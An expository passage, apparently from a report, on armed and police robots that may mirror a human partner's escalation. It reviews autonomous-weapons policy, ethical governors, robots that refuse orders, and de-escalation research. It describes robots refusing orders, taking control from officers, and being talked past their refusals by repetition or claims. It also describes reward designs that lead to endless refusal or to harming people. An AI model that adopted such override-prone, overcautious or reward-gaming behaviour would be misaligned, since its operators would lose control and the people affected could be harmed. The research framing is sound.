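A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the update would guard against bad targeting recommendations from AI advisers as well as mistakes by autonomous weapons.

Congress may also write parts of the directive into law. In June, a Senate committee approved a defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and final passage was uncertain in July. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the Senate text does not explain what human judgment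 would look like in practice.

The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Britain and the treaty talks

British policy uses different words for a similar idea. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain's main rulebook on military AI requires "appropriate human oversight". A broader policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context, and accepts either live supervision or limits that people set in advance. These two methods could work very differently when a soldier panics, because a live supervisor may also be panicking, while the limits were probably set in a calmer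 moment. Neither the British nor the American wording requires armies to prefer either method.

Governments have argued for more than ten years about whether to add a treaty to these national policies. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal.

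Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

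Under a compromise, government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

A binding treaty might still not cover robots that copy human escalation. UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty with that scope would exclude a robot that fires at a target chosen by a frightened soldier. The experts could widen the scope by defining human control to require more than a person's approval. For example, the person could also need enough time and an independent source of information.

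### When the human escalates and the machine goes along

Most of these weapons rules guard against a machine that acts without a human. Suppose instead that a sergeant under fire from the apartment building sees something move behind a window. The armed robot beside him treats his alarm as evidence and marks the window as a threat. He selects the window as the target, and the robot fires and kills a child. The table compares this case with one in which the robot chose the window by itself.

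| Safeguard | The robot chooses the window | The sergeant chooses it and the robot goes along |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over force | In doubt, because nobody chose this target | Apparently present, because the sergeant chose it |
| Senior review before fielding | Required unless officials waive it | Not required if the robot only fires at targets people select |
| Duty to stop when an attack departs from human intentions | Could prevent the shot | Little help, because the sergeant wanted to fire |
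| Off switch | The sergeant could use it | The sergeant has no wish to use it |
| Records in the Senate bill | Could show why the robot chose the window | Could show that his alarm raised the robot's estimate |
| Treaty based on the UN definition | Covers the robot | Does not cover the robot |

A semi-autonomous weapon can point out targets and time its shots, so it could mirror a soldier in both ways and still be exempt from the senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the department should update its definitions, although not for this reason. To address the gap, the department could require a review of any armed system that uses its operator's behaviour as evidence about a target.

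Even the directive's central concern, the "unintended engagement", fits this case poorly. The term means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage. The sergeant did not mean to shoot a child, so the killing might count as one. But if he had shot a surrendering man out of anger, he would have hit the person he intended to hit. That would break the law of armed conflict, but it would not clearly be the kind of failure the directive is meant to prevent.

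Military law already punishes soldiers who kill unlawfully, so a defender of the directive could argue that it does not need to cover human escalation. That is a fair answer to the shooting of the surrendering man, but it is less convincing for the child at the window, because punishing the sergeant would not correct a robot that made his fear look like evidence.

Some of the directive's less prominent requirements could help. Tests must look for unanticipated behaviour, and the department counts faulty interaction between people and machines as a possible cause of failure. A tester could therefore show a robot the same scene beside a calm operator and an alarmed one, although the directive does not specifically require this test. Relevant staff must also be able to audit a system's data sources. An autonomous weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change beyond what was earlier approved.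 An army could apply that rule to a machine that has spent months adapting to one soldier.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover advisers such as Maven, software that proposes targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-driven kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring more advisers under the directive. But if the new definition still exempted systems in which a person selects each target, an adviser that copies human escalation could still be exempt from senior review.

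### Who makes the moral decision?

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO call a decision moral if it affects human values such as life, safety or privacy. They want humans to make all such decisions, though a machine may carry them out. Their team design patterns are reusable ways to divide this work between humans and machines.

For example, a surveillance drone could fly itself until the person watching it noticed civilians below and took over. Alternatively, before the mission, someone could forbid it to fly low over civilians. The table covers six of the ten patterns. Its last column extends them to a case they do not address, in which the human escalates.

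| Arrangement | Who makes the moral decision | Where a second opinion could enter |
|---|---|---|
| A machine analyses the options with a human | The human, with the machine's support | The machine gives its estimate before it learns what the human prefers |
| A human watches the machine and takes over when necessary | The human on watch | Another person watches the human's decisions |
| Humans set limits before the mission | The planners | The limits bind the soldier on the scene |
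| Planners set limits and a human can adjust them at the last moment | The planners and the soldier | The soldier can tighten the limits alone but needs approval to loosen them |
| A machine recognises a moral decision and alerts a human | The human | The alert also goes to someone who is not in danger |
| A machine decides by using a model of morality | The machine | A human must approve any use of force |

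Having a human watch the machine and take over is the weakest arrangement against mirroring. It gives the human control just as the situation becomes dangerous, and nobody has the job of checking what that human does next. An alert that reaches only the frightened soldier has a similar weakness, because it may make him pause but still leaves him to decide alone.

Limits set in advance do not change when a soldier panics, but the planners who set them know less about the situation. A ban on striking the apartment building might leave the soldiers exposed to fire even though the family it was meant to protect had already fled. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance while letting people adjust them later.

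Another proposal would limit where autonomous weapons can operate. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system, can fire at incoming missiles by itself, but crews use that mode only in open water. Armies could similarly allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but ban them in towns, where they might otherwise add to a soldier's escalation among civilians.

A second opinion takes time and attention. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers in a virtual-reality mission with an unarmed robot dog, searching for victims and suspects after an explosion. Several soldiers valued human control but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they could not tell what the robot was doing out of sight. The mission involved no decisions to fire, but soldiers would probably object more strongly to the workload in combat. An army could require a second approval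 only for the few actions that might kill someone.

### Unlawful orders and responsibility

Human soldiers must obey lawful orders but refuse clearly unlawful ones, and this duty to refuse could interrupt escalation. In American military law, following orders is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders, but a court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 people. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He then arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers to safety.

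Thompson resisted escalation instead of copying it, but the law requires such resistance only in extreme cases. A soldier has no general right to refuse an order because it is unwise or more forceful than necessary. A machine that refused only clearly unlawful orders would therefore still go along with much lawful escalation.

Commanders can be criminally responsible for what their soldiers do. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, a military commander is liable if he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish them. This rule is hard to apply to machines because a robot cannot commit a crime. The commander could still be liable for deciding to use the robot, for example if he sent it into a town knowing that it fired at civilians.

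A machine has neither the soldier's duty nor the commander's liability, for the same reasons that a police robot has no duty to intervene. Directive 3000.09 places its duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. If a robot refuses an unlawful order, it does so because people designed it to, and those people are responsible for both its refusals and its failures to refuse.

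Mirroring could leave nobody guilty of a crime. Under the court's statute, attacking civilians is a war crime only if the attacker meant to attack civilians. The sergeant sincerely believed he was shooting at a fighter, and the robot's designers did not intend the death. The state could still be responsible for inadequate precautions, much as the European Court of Human Rights held the United Kingdom responsible in *McCann*.

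Van Diggelen and colleagues warn of the opposite injustice, in which a person takes the blame for a badly designed system that never gave them real control. The sergeant could face this if investigators knew only that he had selected the window. Records of how his alarm affected the robot would help them judge him fairly.

CFR describes the June memorandum as placing accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with an outside regulator. But the memorandum's accountability clause deals with censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and does not mention mistaken targets. The directive's duty of care is more useful here. An army could apply it to mirroring by making a named officer responsible for deciding which of a soldier's reactions, if any, a machine may treat as evidence of a threat.

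## Can a machine be built to hold back when its partner escalates?

Engineers have built simple machines that refuse some orders or block some uses of force. The published examples are simulations, mathematical models and a small humanoid robot. None appears to have worked beside a police officer or soldier who was escalating. Their designers mostly wanted to prevent unlawful or unsafe acts. Whether these machines would also avoid copying a partner's escalation depends on where they get their evidence.

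### The ethical governor

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe as part of the control software for an armed military robot. It takes its name from the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it checks every lethal action before the robot can perform it. The robot may fire only if four conditions hold:

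- **Identification:** the robot has identified the target with more certainty than a threshold that people set before the mission.
- **Prohibitions:** the attack breaks none of the prohibitions in the robot's memory, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
- **Obligation:** at least one rule for this mission requires the attack.
- **Proportionality:** some choice of weapon and aiming point keeps the expected civilian harm within a limit, which rises with the military importance of the target.

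If any condition fails, the governor blocks the shot and reports the reason. The obligation condition makes the governor stricter than the law, which permits many attacks that no order requires.

Arkin's team tested the governor in simulations. In one, an uncrewed plane found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, as American forces had in Afghanistan in 2006. The plane's control software proposed an attack, as it did for every enemy it identified. The governor blocked the attack because attacking cultural property was prohibited. In another simulation, the target was a convoy near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found an aiming point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

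A governor like this would stop a robot from joining a soldier who fired into a cemetery. It would be less effective against a soldier's exaggerated view of a threat, because that view could enter through the governor's inputs. If the robot counted the soldier's alarm as evidence, the alarm could push its certainty above the threshold without breaking any prohibition. The proportionality limit has a similar weakness. In the prototype's illustrative scale, a target of importance 2 justifies only low collateral damage, while one of importance 5 justifies high damage. A frightened commander who changed a 2 to a 5 would loosen the limit without changing any rule. To prevent mirroring, a designer would have to protect these inputs as carefully as the rules.

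Arkin and colleagues limit how the software can change its rules. It may adjust them between missions, but it must explain each change to the operator and may not learn new ones during a mission. A robot with this restriction could not slowly adopt one soldier's threshold for force while on patrol.

The operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction, but the two directions have different requirements.

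| Governor's decision | Operator overrides it? | Result | People needed for the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | Robot cannot fire | – |
| Hold fire | Yes | Robot can fire | Two |
| Fire | No | Robot can fire | – |
| Fire | Yes | Robot cannot fire | One |

Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must enter codes to permit a shot that the governor has blocked. The operator must also read and acknowledge an explanation of each rule the shot would break, and the system then notifies higher authorities. The operator can stop a shot immediately, without a second person. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

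### A short list of things not to attack

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue that the governor is too ambitious, because software that weighs proportionality and resolves conflicts between rules could introduce fatal errors. With their "minimally just" weapon, people choose the target as they do now, and the weapon checks only for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. It aborts if it unexpectedly detects one of these where it is about to strike.

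Even this short list requires reliable image recognition. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which marks that looked like ordinary wear made software misread a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. Another team then tested software that first had to find the sign in a whole scene, and that software recognised the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz find the second result encouraging but want open testing under realistic conditions.

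A police version might refuse to spray anyone who was lying face down or holding up empty hands. That would help if the man outside the shop surrendered while the officer was still shouting. But a man with one hand in his coat would fit neither description, so the robot could keep copying the officer until the man gave up.

### Robots that test an order before accepting it

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, programmed a robot to test spoken orders. They list five questions that a robot should be able to answer before it accepts one:

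1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do this now, given its other tasks?
4. Does its role oblige it to obey this person?
5. Would the action break a moral or safety rule?

The last two questions combine in a single rule of inference:

obliged(φ) ∧ ¬permitted(¬φ) ⇒ goal(φ)

The robot adopts an action as a goal if its role obliges it to take that action and nothing permits it not to. It is always permitted not to take an unsafe action, meaning one that might harm anyone.

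In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot called Nao to walk forward when its sonar had found no support ahead. The robot refused and explained why. The person repeated the order, and the robot refused again because walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

The promise to catch the robot worked because the safety rule allowed exceptions. A frightened officer could get past a police robot's refusal in the same way by shouting that the man had a gun, and she might sincerely believe it. But unlike a promise about what the speaker will do, her claim is about something the robot's camera may be able to check. A designer could have the robot point its camera at the man in response to the claim, without letting the claim itself lift the refusal.

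People can also overcome a robot's refusal by repeating the order. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people told a Nao robot to knock over towers of drink cans. It obeyed until they chose the red tower, which it had just finished building. Then it protested and showed signs of distress, but after three repeated requests it knocked the tower over. The researchers conclude that such protests can dissuade people from some actions. But an alarmed officer is likely to repeat an order, so a police robot should not treat repetition as a reason to comply.

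Briggs and colleagues also cite early evidence that a robot should refuse an improper order plainly. Asking for clarification instead may badly influence the person who gave the order and bystanders. For example, asking "Do you want me to spray him?" could make spraying sound like an ordinary option.

### Lessons from guide dogs

A helper shows intelligent disobedience when it refuses an order that would cause harm, as a guide dog does when it will not step into traffic. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that AI teammates need this ability because a machine that only obeys can never contribute more than its user's judgement. The machine needs a standing goal, such as keeping people safe. It must understand the order, infer how the person plans to carry it out and check whether that plan conflicts with the goal. If it does, the machine can ask a question, propose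 another plan or refuse.

Mirsky also gives a scale of agency from 0 to 5, with a form of disobedience for each level. The last column of the table applies the scale to the robot outside the shop.

| Level | Freedom of the machine | What disobedience could look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None, though a fault might look like disobedience |
| 1 | Supports what the person does | It reports, unasked, that the camera shows no weapon |
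| 2 | Acts alone on some small tasks | It ignores an order to aim the nozzle |
| 3 | Acts alone in some conditions | It briefly takes control from the officer |
| 4 | Acts alone within limits | It leaves its patrol area, against its limits, to fetch help |
| 5 | Acts alone in all conditions | It rejects its mission |

To hold back, a robot needs only the abilities at levels 1 and 2. A guide dog that refuses to cross a road is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3.

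The comparison with guide dogs is limited because a guide dog that disobeys protects the person who gave the order, who will usually be grateful, while a police robot that refuses to spray a man protects someone the officer may see as an enemy. Mirsky recommends studying disobedience in fully cooperative settings, such as work with guide robots, before trying it in law enforcement.

A badly chosen reward could also make a robot refuse for the wrong reason. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a leader who proposes actions and a follower who can see which are harmful. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one, but gains nothing when the leader reaches the goal. If a safe path to the goal exists, the leader reaches the goal when both play optimally. Otherwise they can end up in a "safety trap", where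 the follower prevents harm for ever and the leader never reaches the goal.

In a trap, a robot that blocked 20 harmful orders would score 20 points, while one that helped end the encounter peacefully after a single order might score nothing. A designer should therefore reward good outcomes instead of counting refusals. The model also assumes that the follower never makes a mistake, that the situation does not change on its own and that only the leader is at risk. Police encounters break all three assumptions. Endless waiting may even be the right choice when a man is alone in a locked room, but not when he is holding a hostage.

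Testers would also need to check why a robot held back. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) argue in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey* that true disobedience requires some understanding of the order. A robot that stayed still because a siren drowned out the officer's order would seem restrained in a trial, but it might advance when it could hear the order.

### When does disobedience serve a fallible person?

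Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved a general result about this. In their model, a person and a robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of it matters. The robot estimates these weights from the person's orders and then picks the action that its estimate favours. The person sometimes gives a poor order, but gives better ones more often:

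P(order a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/β)

Q(a) is the value of action a to the person, and β measures how erratic the person is. As β approaches zero, the person always gives the best order. The robot's advantage over one that always obeys is:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the order]

By the theorem, a robot that makes the best possible use of the orders never does worse than one that obeys blindly, so its Δ is never negative. It does better unless the person always gives the best order, but to do so it must sometimes disobey.

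Suppose waiting is worth two points more than advancing on a man, and β is 2. The officer then correctly orders the robot to wait with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and mistakenly orders an advance 27% of the time. A robot that had learned her values would always wait, which would gain her an average of 0.54 points per order.

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. In simulations, when Milli and colleagues removed some of the features that mattered to the person from the robot's model, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was less harmful, because it made the robot more obedient and still left it with an advantage over one that always obeyed.

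In the example, suppose advancing is two points better than waiting whenever a child is standing behind the man, but the robot's model doesn't include bystanders. The robot would wrongly wait in every such encounter, while the officer would still be wrong only 27% of the time. If more than 27% of encounters involved a child, she would be better off with an obedient robot.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys a set number of orders (ten in their simulation) and tests whether it would have chosen to follow each one if that order were its only information about the person. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with a sound model should almost always choose to follow the order. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying.

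This check might not detect fear. In the model, the person's mistakes are random and tend to cancel out over many orders, but a frightened officer's mistakes lean towards force. A robot that treated her mistakes as random would conclude that she valued force more than she did, and might then choose force even when she was calm. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not make mistakes in the way their model assumes.

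They advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but making today's robots err on the side of obedience. This advice is incomplete for a machine that can hurt someone, because wrongly obeying an order to spray injures a harmless man, while wrongly obeying an order to stop may cause a delay or leave a threat unanswered.

### Down at once, up only on evidence

An asymmetric rule would let the machine reduce force as soon as its partner does, but increase force only on evidence of its own. No published design appears to state the rule in this general form. The closest precedent is the governor's override, which requires two people to permit fire but only one to stop it.

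A strict version of the rule is:

r = min(h, e)

Here r is the robot's level of force, h is the officer's, and e is the highest level that the robot's own evidence supports. That evidence is what its sensors detect about the man. It excludes the officer's voice, heart rate and drawn pistol, although these may prompt the robot to point its camera at the man.

The table applies the rule to the encounter outside the shop, with two possible endings. Level 0 is no threat, 1 is a spoken warning, 2 is a drawn or aimed weapon, and 3 is the use of force.

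| What happens | Officer (h) | Robot's evidence (e) | Robot that mirrors | Robot under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man stands still with his hands visible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He puts a hand in his coat, and she draws her pistol | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| He takes out a phone, but she keeps aiming | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| She recognises the phone and holsters her pistol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Alternative:* he pulls out a knife and runs at her, and she fires | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
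| *Alternative:* she holsters her pistol, but the robot mistakes the phone for a gun | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The rule makes the biggest difference when the man takes out the phone but the officer is still afraid. In the last row, the robot's mistake does no harm because the officer has already reduced her use of force. The robot should still tell her what it thinks it has detected, in case she is the one who is wrong.

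In the loop-gain model, the robot no longer adds a share of the officer's force to her own. But her escalation could still affect the robot through the man's reaction. If she grabs him and he pulls away, the camera records real resistance, which she provoked. To limit this, a designer could require evidence of danger to a person, not just resistance, before the robot aims or sprays.

### Danger to the officer, tricks and mistakes

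An officer could object that she most needs the robot's help when she has seen something it has missed. The rule denies her the robot's force in that case. She still has her own weapons, so she is no worse off than she would be alone, unless she has taken a risk because she expected the robot to cover her. Her training would have to make clear that the robot might not cover her.

The strict formula also needs an exception. If the man stabs the officer and she drops her pistol, her level falls to 0, and the robot would stand down just when she needs it. The robot should lower its force to match hers only when she lowers hers deliberately, for example by holstering her pistol or ordering it to stop. If its sensors detect an attack on her, it should be able to defend her without waiting for her to act. Arkin and colleagues make a similar distinction for soldiers. A robot doesn't need to defend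 itself, so it can put civilian lives above its own survival, but it may still defend soldiers under attack.

Opponents might also exploit a machine's restraint. *Digital Escalation Potential*, an article on the military ethics site Ethik und Militär, warns that if an enemy reads restraint as weakness, measures meant to promote peace will generally cause escalation. This is a serious objection to a machine that does not respond to attacks, but it is weaker against the asymmetric rule, because the robot still responds to what the opponent does even though it ignores its partner's fear. An enemy gains nothing by attacking in plain view but does gain an advantage by hiding a weapon, because the robot waits for evidence.

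An enemy could also fake signs of protection, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition store to stop a minimally just weapon from attacking it. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be a war crime, and that armies could expose it by checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross. On the street, a man might raise his hands to make the robot stand down and then reach for a knife. The robot could respond to the knife as new evidence, though it would lose a moment.

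A robot that misreads a scene could threaten an unarmed man or hold back from an armed one. Suppose the officer takes 20% of unarmed men to be armed, and the robot makes the same mistake with 10%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 2% of unarmed men, so a robot following the rule would wrongly threaten 2% of them, compared with 20% for a robot that mirrored her. But if she also overlooks 5% of armed men and the robot overlooks 10%, the robot following the rule would hold back from 14.5% of armed men, compared with 5% if it mirrored her.

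Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the men are armed and how much harm each mistake does. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* similarly argues that critics of autonomous weapons often treat reliability as a simple measure. The benefit also shrinks if the officer and the robot make the same mistakes, for example because the street is dark. If the robot misjudged only men she had also misjudged, it would wrongly threaten 10% of unarmed men. A thermal camera or a different viewing angle could therefore be more useful than a clearer view of what she can already see.

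### Who can overrule the machine, and who is to blame?

A machine that nobody could overrule would pose a different danger. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine must justify every refusal and that people should be able to override some of them. Users could overrule a refusal that protects only themselves, or one based on law or ethics if they understood the violation and accepted liability for it. They could not overrule a refusal that protects other people, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

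These categories overlap in police work. An order to spray a harmless man is unlawful, and the officer could override a refusal on that ground alone, but the order also endangers someone else, which should rule out an override. Protection for the man should take priority, because otherwise she could have him hurt by accepting liability. Yet a robot that refused everything dangerous to others could never use force, even to stop a stabbing.

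The asymmetric rule could solve this problem. The robot could use lawful force that its own evidence supported, and any officer could stop it at any time. Two people, at least one of them away from the scene, would have to approve any force that went beyond that evidence. The remote approver should watch the video of the man before hearing the officer's account, to avoid simply adopting her alarm. Approval takes time, but the officer can still defend herself while she waits.

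The stop control should not depend on the software that judges orders. Mirsky warns that someone could get past a machine's safeguards by exploiting its ability to disobey, and calls for a second layer of protection. A simple switch that cuts power to the nozzle would work even if someone had tricked the robot into ignoring the officer.

Officers might also use a robot to escape blame. Slavkovik and colleagues would transfer liability to whoever overrides a refusal. Arkin and colleagues treat an overridden robot as an extension of the soldier, who accepts all responsibility. Either approach would make it harder for an officer to blame the machine for force that she demanded. But it could discourage her from overruling a robot that was wrong, since obeying it would be safer for her career.

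The opposite case, in which the robot aims its nozzle and the officer then shoots, is harder because she may claim that the robot agreed with her. A department could state in its policy that the robot's decision covers only its own force and never justifies hers. The people who wrote the robot's rules would also remain responsible for them. Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility both to those who write rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code.

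### The correct reading on the USS Vincennes

A machine can be right and still fail to prevent harm if its human partners ignore it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their own system's correct reading under extreme stress when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, had supplied the independent evidence that the asymmetric rule requires, yet the crew could fire without resolving the disagreement. An ethical governor would have blocked the shot until two people overrode it. Arkin and colleagues also propose a lighter check for weapons under a person's direct control. If a shot would break a rule, the system displays a warning, and the operator must pull the trigger again to fire. A crew convinced it was under attack might still have fired, but it would have had to confront the contrary reading first.

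How people respond to a machine that disagrees with them may depend on whether they see it as a tool or a teammate. In *A New Theory of Robot Conflict and Compromise*, Matthews, Cumings and colleagues propose that someone who sees a robot as an advanced tool will treat a disagreement as technical and give way only if they trust its performance. Someone who sees it as a humanlike teammate will take the disagreement more personally, and whether they compromise will depend on their trust in the relationship. If the theory is right, an officer who had patrolled with a robot for years might see its refusal as disloyal, even if its camera had an excellent record.

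A robot warning an officer who has a second to decide should begin with the one fact that could change her mind, such as "phone in his hand", and keep its other reasons for later. Mirsky cites a study in which operators performed better when they could ask for a machine's reasons than when it gave them in a fixed order, but this officer has no time to ask.

### Refusing force and blocking it

The robot's refusal does not stop the officer from shooting. In the contagious-fire experiment, about half of the officers shot the man even when their colleagues stayed calm. A robot that stood still beside such an officer would add no force, but the man might still die.

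A designer might therefore want the robot to do more, such as rolling into the officer's line of fire or locking her pistol. This would interfere with her own action, which is level 3 on Mirsky's scale, and it needs much stronger evidence than a refusal does. The officer loses the robot's help if it wrongly refuses to spray an armed man, but if it wrongly locks her pistol, she loses her means of defence and could be killed. Overlooking 10% of armed men, as the robot did in the earlier example, might be tolerable if it can only refuse, but not if it can disarm her.

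Speaking up is a middle option between refusing and interfering. If a robot tells an officer that the object in a person's hand is a phone, she still decides whether to use force. But a false report could make her hesitate, and she could ignore a true one, as happened on the *Vincennes*.

Refusal is harder to distinguish from interference when the machine is itself the weapon. A minimally just missile that turns away from a hospital is refusing to strike, but it also prevents the commander from carrying out the attack. The distinction depends on whether the person can still act without the machine. If a robot refuses to help an officer who has a pistol, she can still defend herself. A drone operator with a single missile has no other way to strike, so a designer should demand nearly as much evidence before letting that missile abort as before letting a robot lock an officer's gun.

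## Can a machine calm an encounter?

Besides refusing to add force, a machine could try to calm an encounter by talking to the suspect, coaching the officer or doing a dangerous job in her place. Its designer would first need to know what calms people, and research on that is limited.

### How people calm one another

Pierce, Pepler and colleagues (2023) at York University in Toronto reviewed de-escalation research in *Considerations for Developing Robot-Assisted Crisis De-Escalation Practices* and found no agreed definition of good technique. Most studies measure whether a training course reduces injuries or physical restraint. This is of little help to an engineer, because a course may change an officer's voice, her distance from people and her sympathy for them, and a fall in injuries does not show which change mattered.

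The most detailed guidance comes from emergency psychiatry, where an expert group described a loop in which the clinician listens to the patient, finds something to agree with and then states what the patient should do. The clinician may have to repeat the message a dozen times or more before the patient hears it, but experts think de-escalation often works in under five minutes.

Pierce and colleagues cite a study by Todak and James, who observed police officers in Spokane, Washington. Several of the officers' tactics were associated with calmer behaviour from the public. But officers may have used these tactics because people were already calm, since it is easier to listen to a calm person.

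There is also no good evidence about which technique to use on whom, or in what order. The table shows a scheme from a Canadian training handout that gives four reasons for aggression and a response to each. The last column applies the scheme to the man outside the shop.

| Reason for aggression | Suggested response | What a robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Reduce the threat he perceives | Back away and lower its volume |
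| Frustration | Show that someone has the situation under control | Explain what will happen next |
| Manipulation | Stay detached and refuse to bargain | Offer nothing in return for good behaviour |
| Intimidation | State the consequences of violence | Tell him that officers will arrest him if he attacks |

Pierce and colleagues note that the scheme still needs testing. If it is right, misreading a man could be dangerous, because a warning that suits one who is trying to intimidate the officer would make a frightened man more afraid.

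### A robot that talks

The York team bases its proposals for robots on what human responders do. A robot should move slowly and predictably, keep its distance and speak in a calm, warm but firm voice. In one study, people preferred a robot to move at about one metre a second, slightly below walking speed. Pierce and colleagues suspect that an agitated person would need it to move even more slowly. The robot outside the shop rolled two metres towards the man, which would take two seconds at that speed. A slower advance would startle him less but still bring the robot two metres closer, so it would do better to roll back.

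Where a robot should look depends on the person and the topic. People liked robots that made eye contact during neutral conversations but preferred ones that looked away when the topic was embarrassing. When a robot's head faced them, women wanted more distance from it, while men let it come closer. People also found louder robots less friendly. In another experiment, people trusted a robot more when it communicated by text instead of voice, perhaps because the voice was less expressive than they expected.

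Participants in such studies were not usually in crisis. Pierce and colleagues stress that people may respond differently to a robot than to a human who does the same thing. For example, people reflexively look where another person is looking, but in one test robots did not trigger this reflex. No one had yet tried robot-led de-escalation when the York team wrote.

Making the robot more human-like could backfire. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that makes errors, especially an expressive one. A robot on a noisy street will sometimes mishear people, so a plain machine with a screen might be safer than one with an expressive face.

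People may also prefer a human even when the words are identical. In *‘To whom am I speaking?’* (2025), participants judged the same online chats with a police operator about a crime. They consistently preferred the operator when they believed it was human, and found the explanations clearer. Their ratings of how well the operator treated people and how neutral its decisions were did not differ significantly. The result gives some hope that a machine can seem fair, though someone reporting a crime online is in a much calmer situation than someone at gunpoint.

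The York team recommends "matching" an agitated person to reduce the apparent difference in power. A responder might, for example, sit down when the person sits. If a designer took this to mean matching the person's volume or pace, the robot would copy that person's escalation instead of the officer's, and the encounter could escalate in the same way.

Pierce and colleagues doubt that fixed rules, such as moving back a metre when someone's voice gets 25% louder, would work. They suggest reinforcement learning, in which software learns to choose actions that earn a reward. Practising on people in crisis would be unethical, so the software could learn from recordings, including police body-camera footage. Unlike imitation learning, this method can favour a rare choice that worked over a common one that failed. But if officers in the footage seldom backed away, the software would have little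 evidence of what happens when they do.

The reward is also hard to define. Pierce and colleagues point out that software rewarded for reducing agitation could earn that reward by making the person lose consciousness. A designer would have to penalize the robot for injuries and for using force, even if the person became quiet.

### Robots that object to abuse

Sometimes the officer is the one who needs calming, for example because she is insulting the man. In a doctoral thesis, *Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts*, Mott (2024) tested how a robot should object to a teammate's misconduct. One experiment was in person and the other online, and both used a Furhat, a robot that displays an animated face. In the scenario, the robot helped two people build a circuit. The misconduct included a playful prank, cheating and bullying, and the robot's replies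 varied from blunt statements to vague hints.

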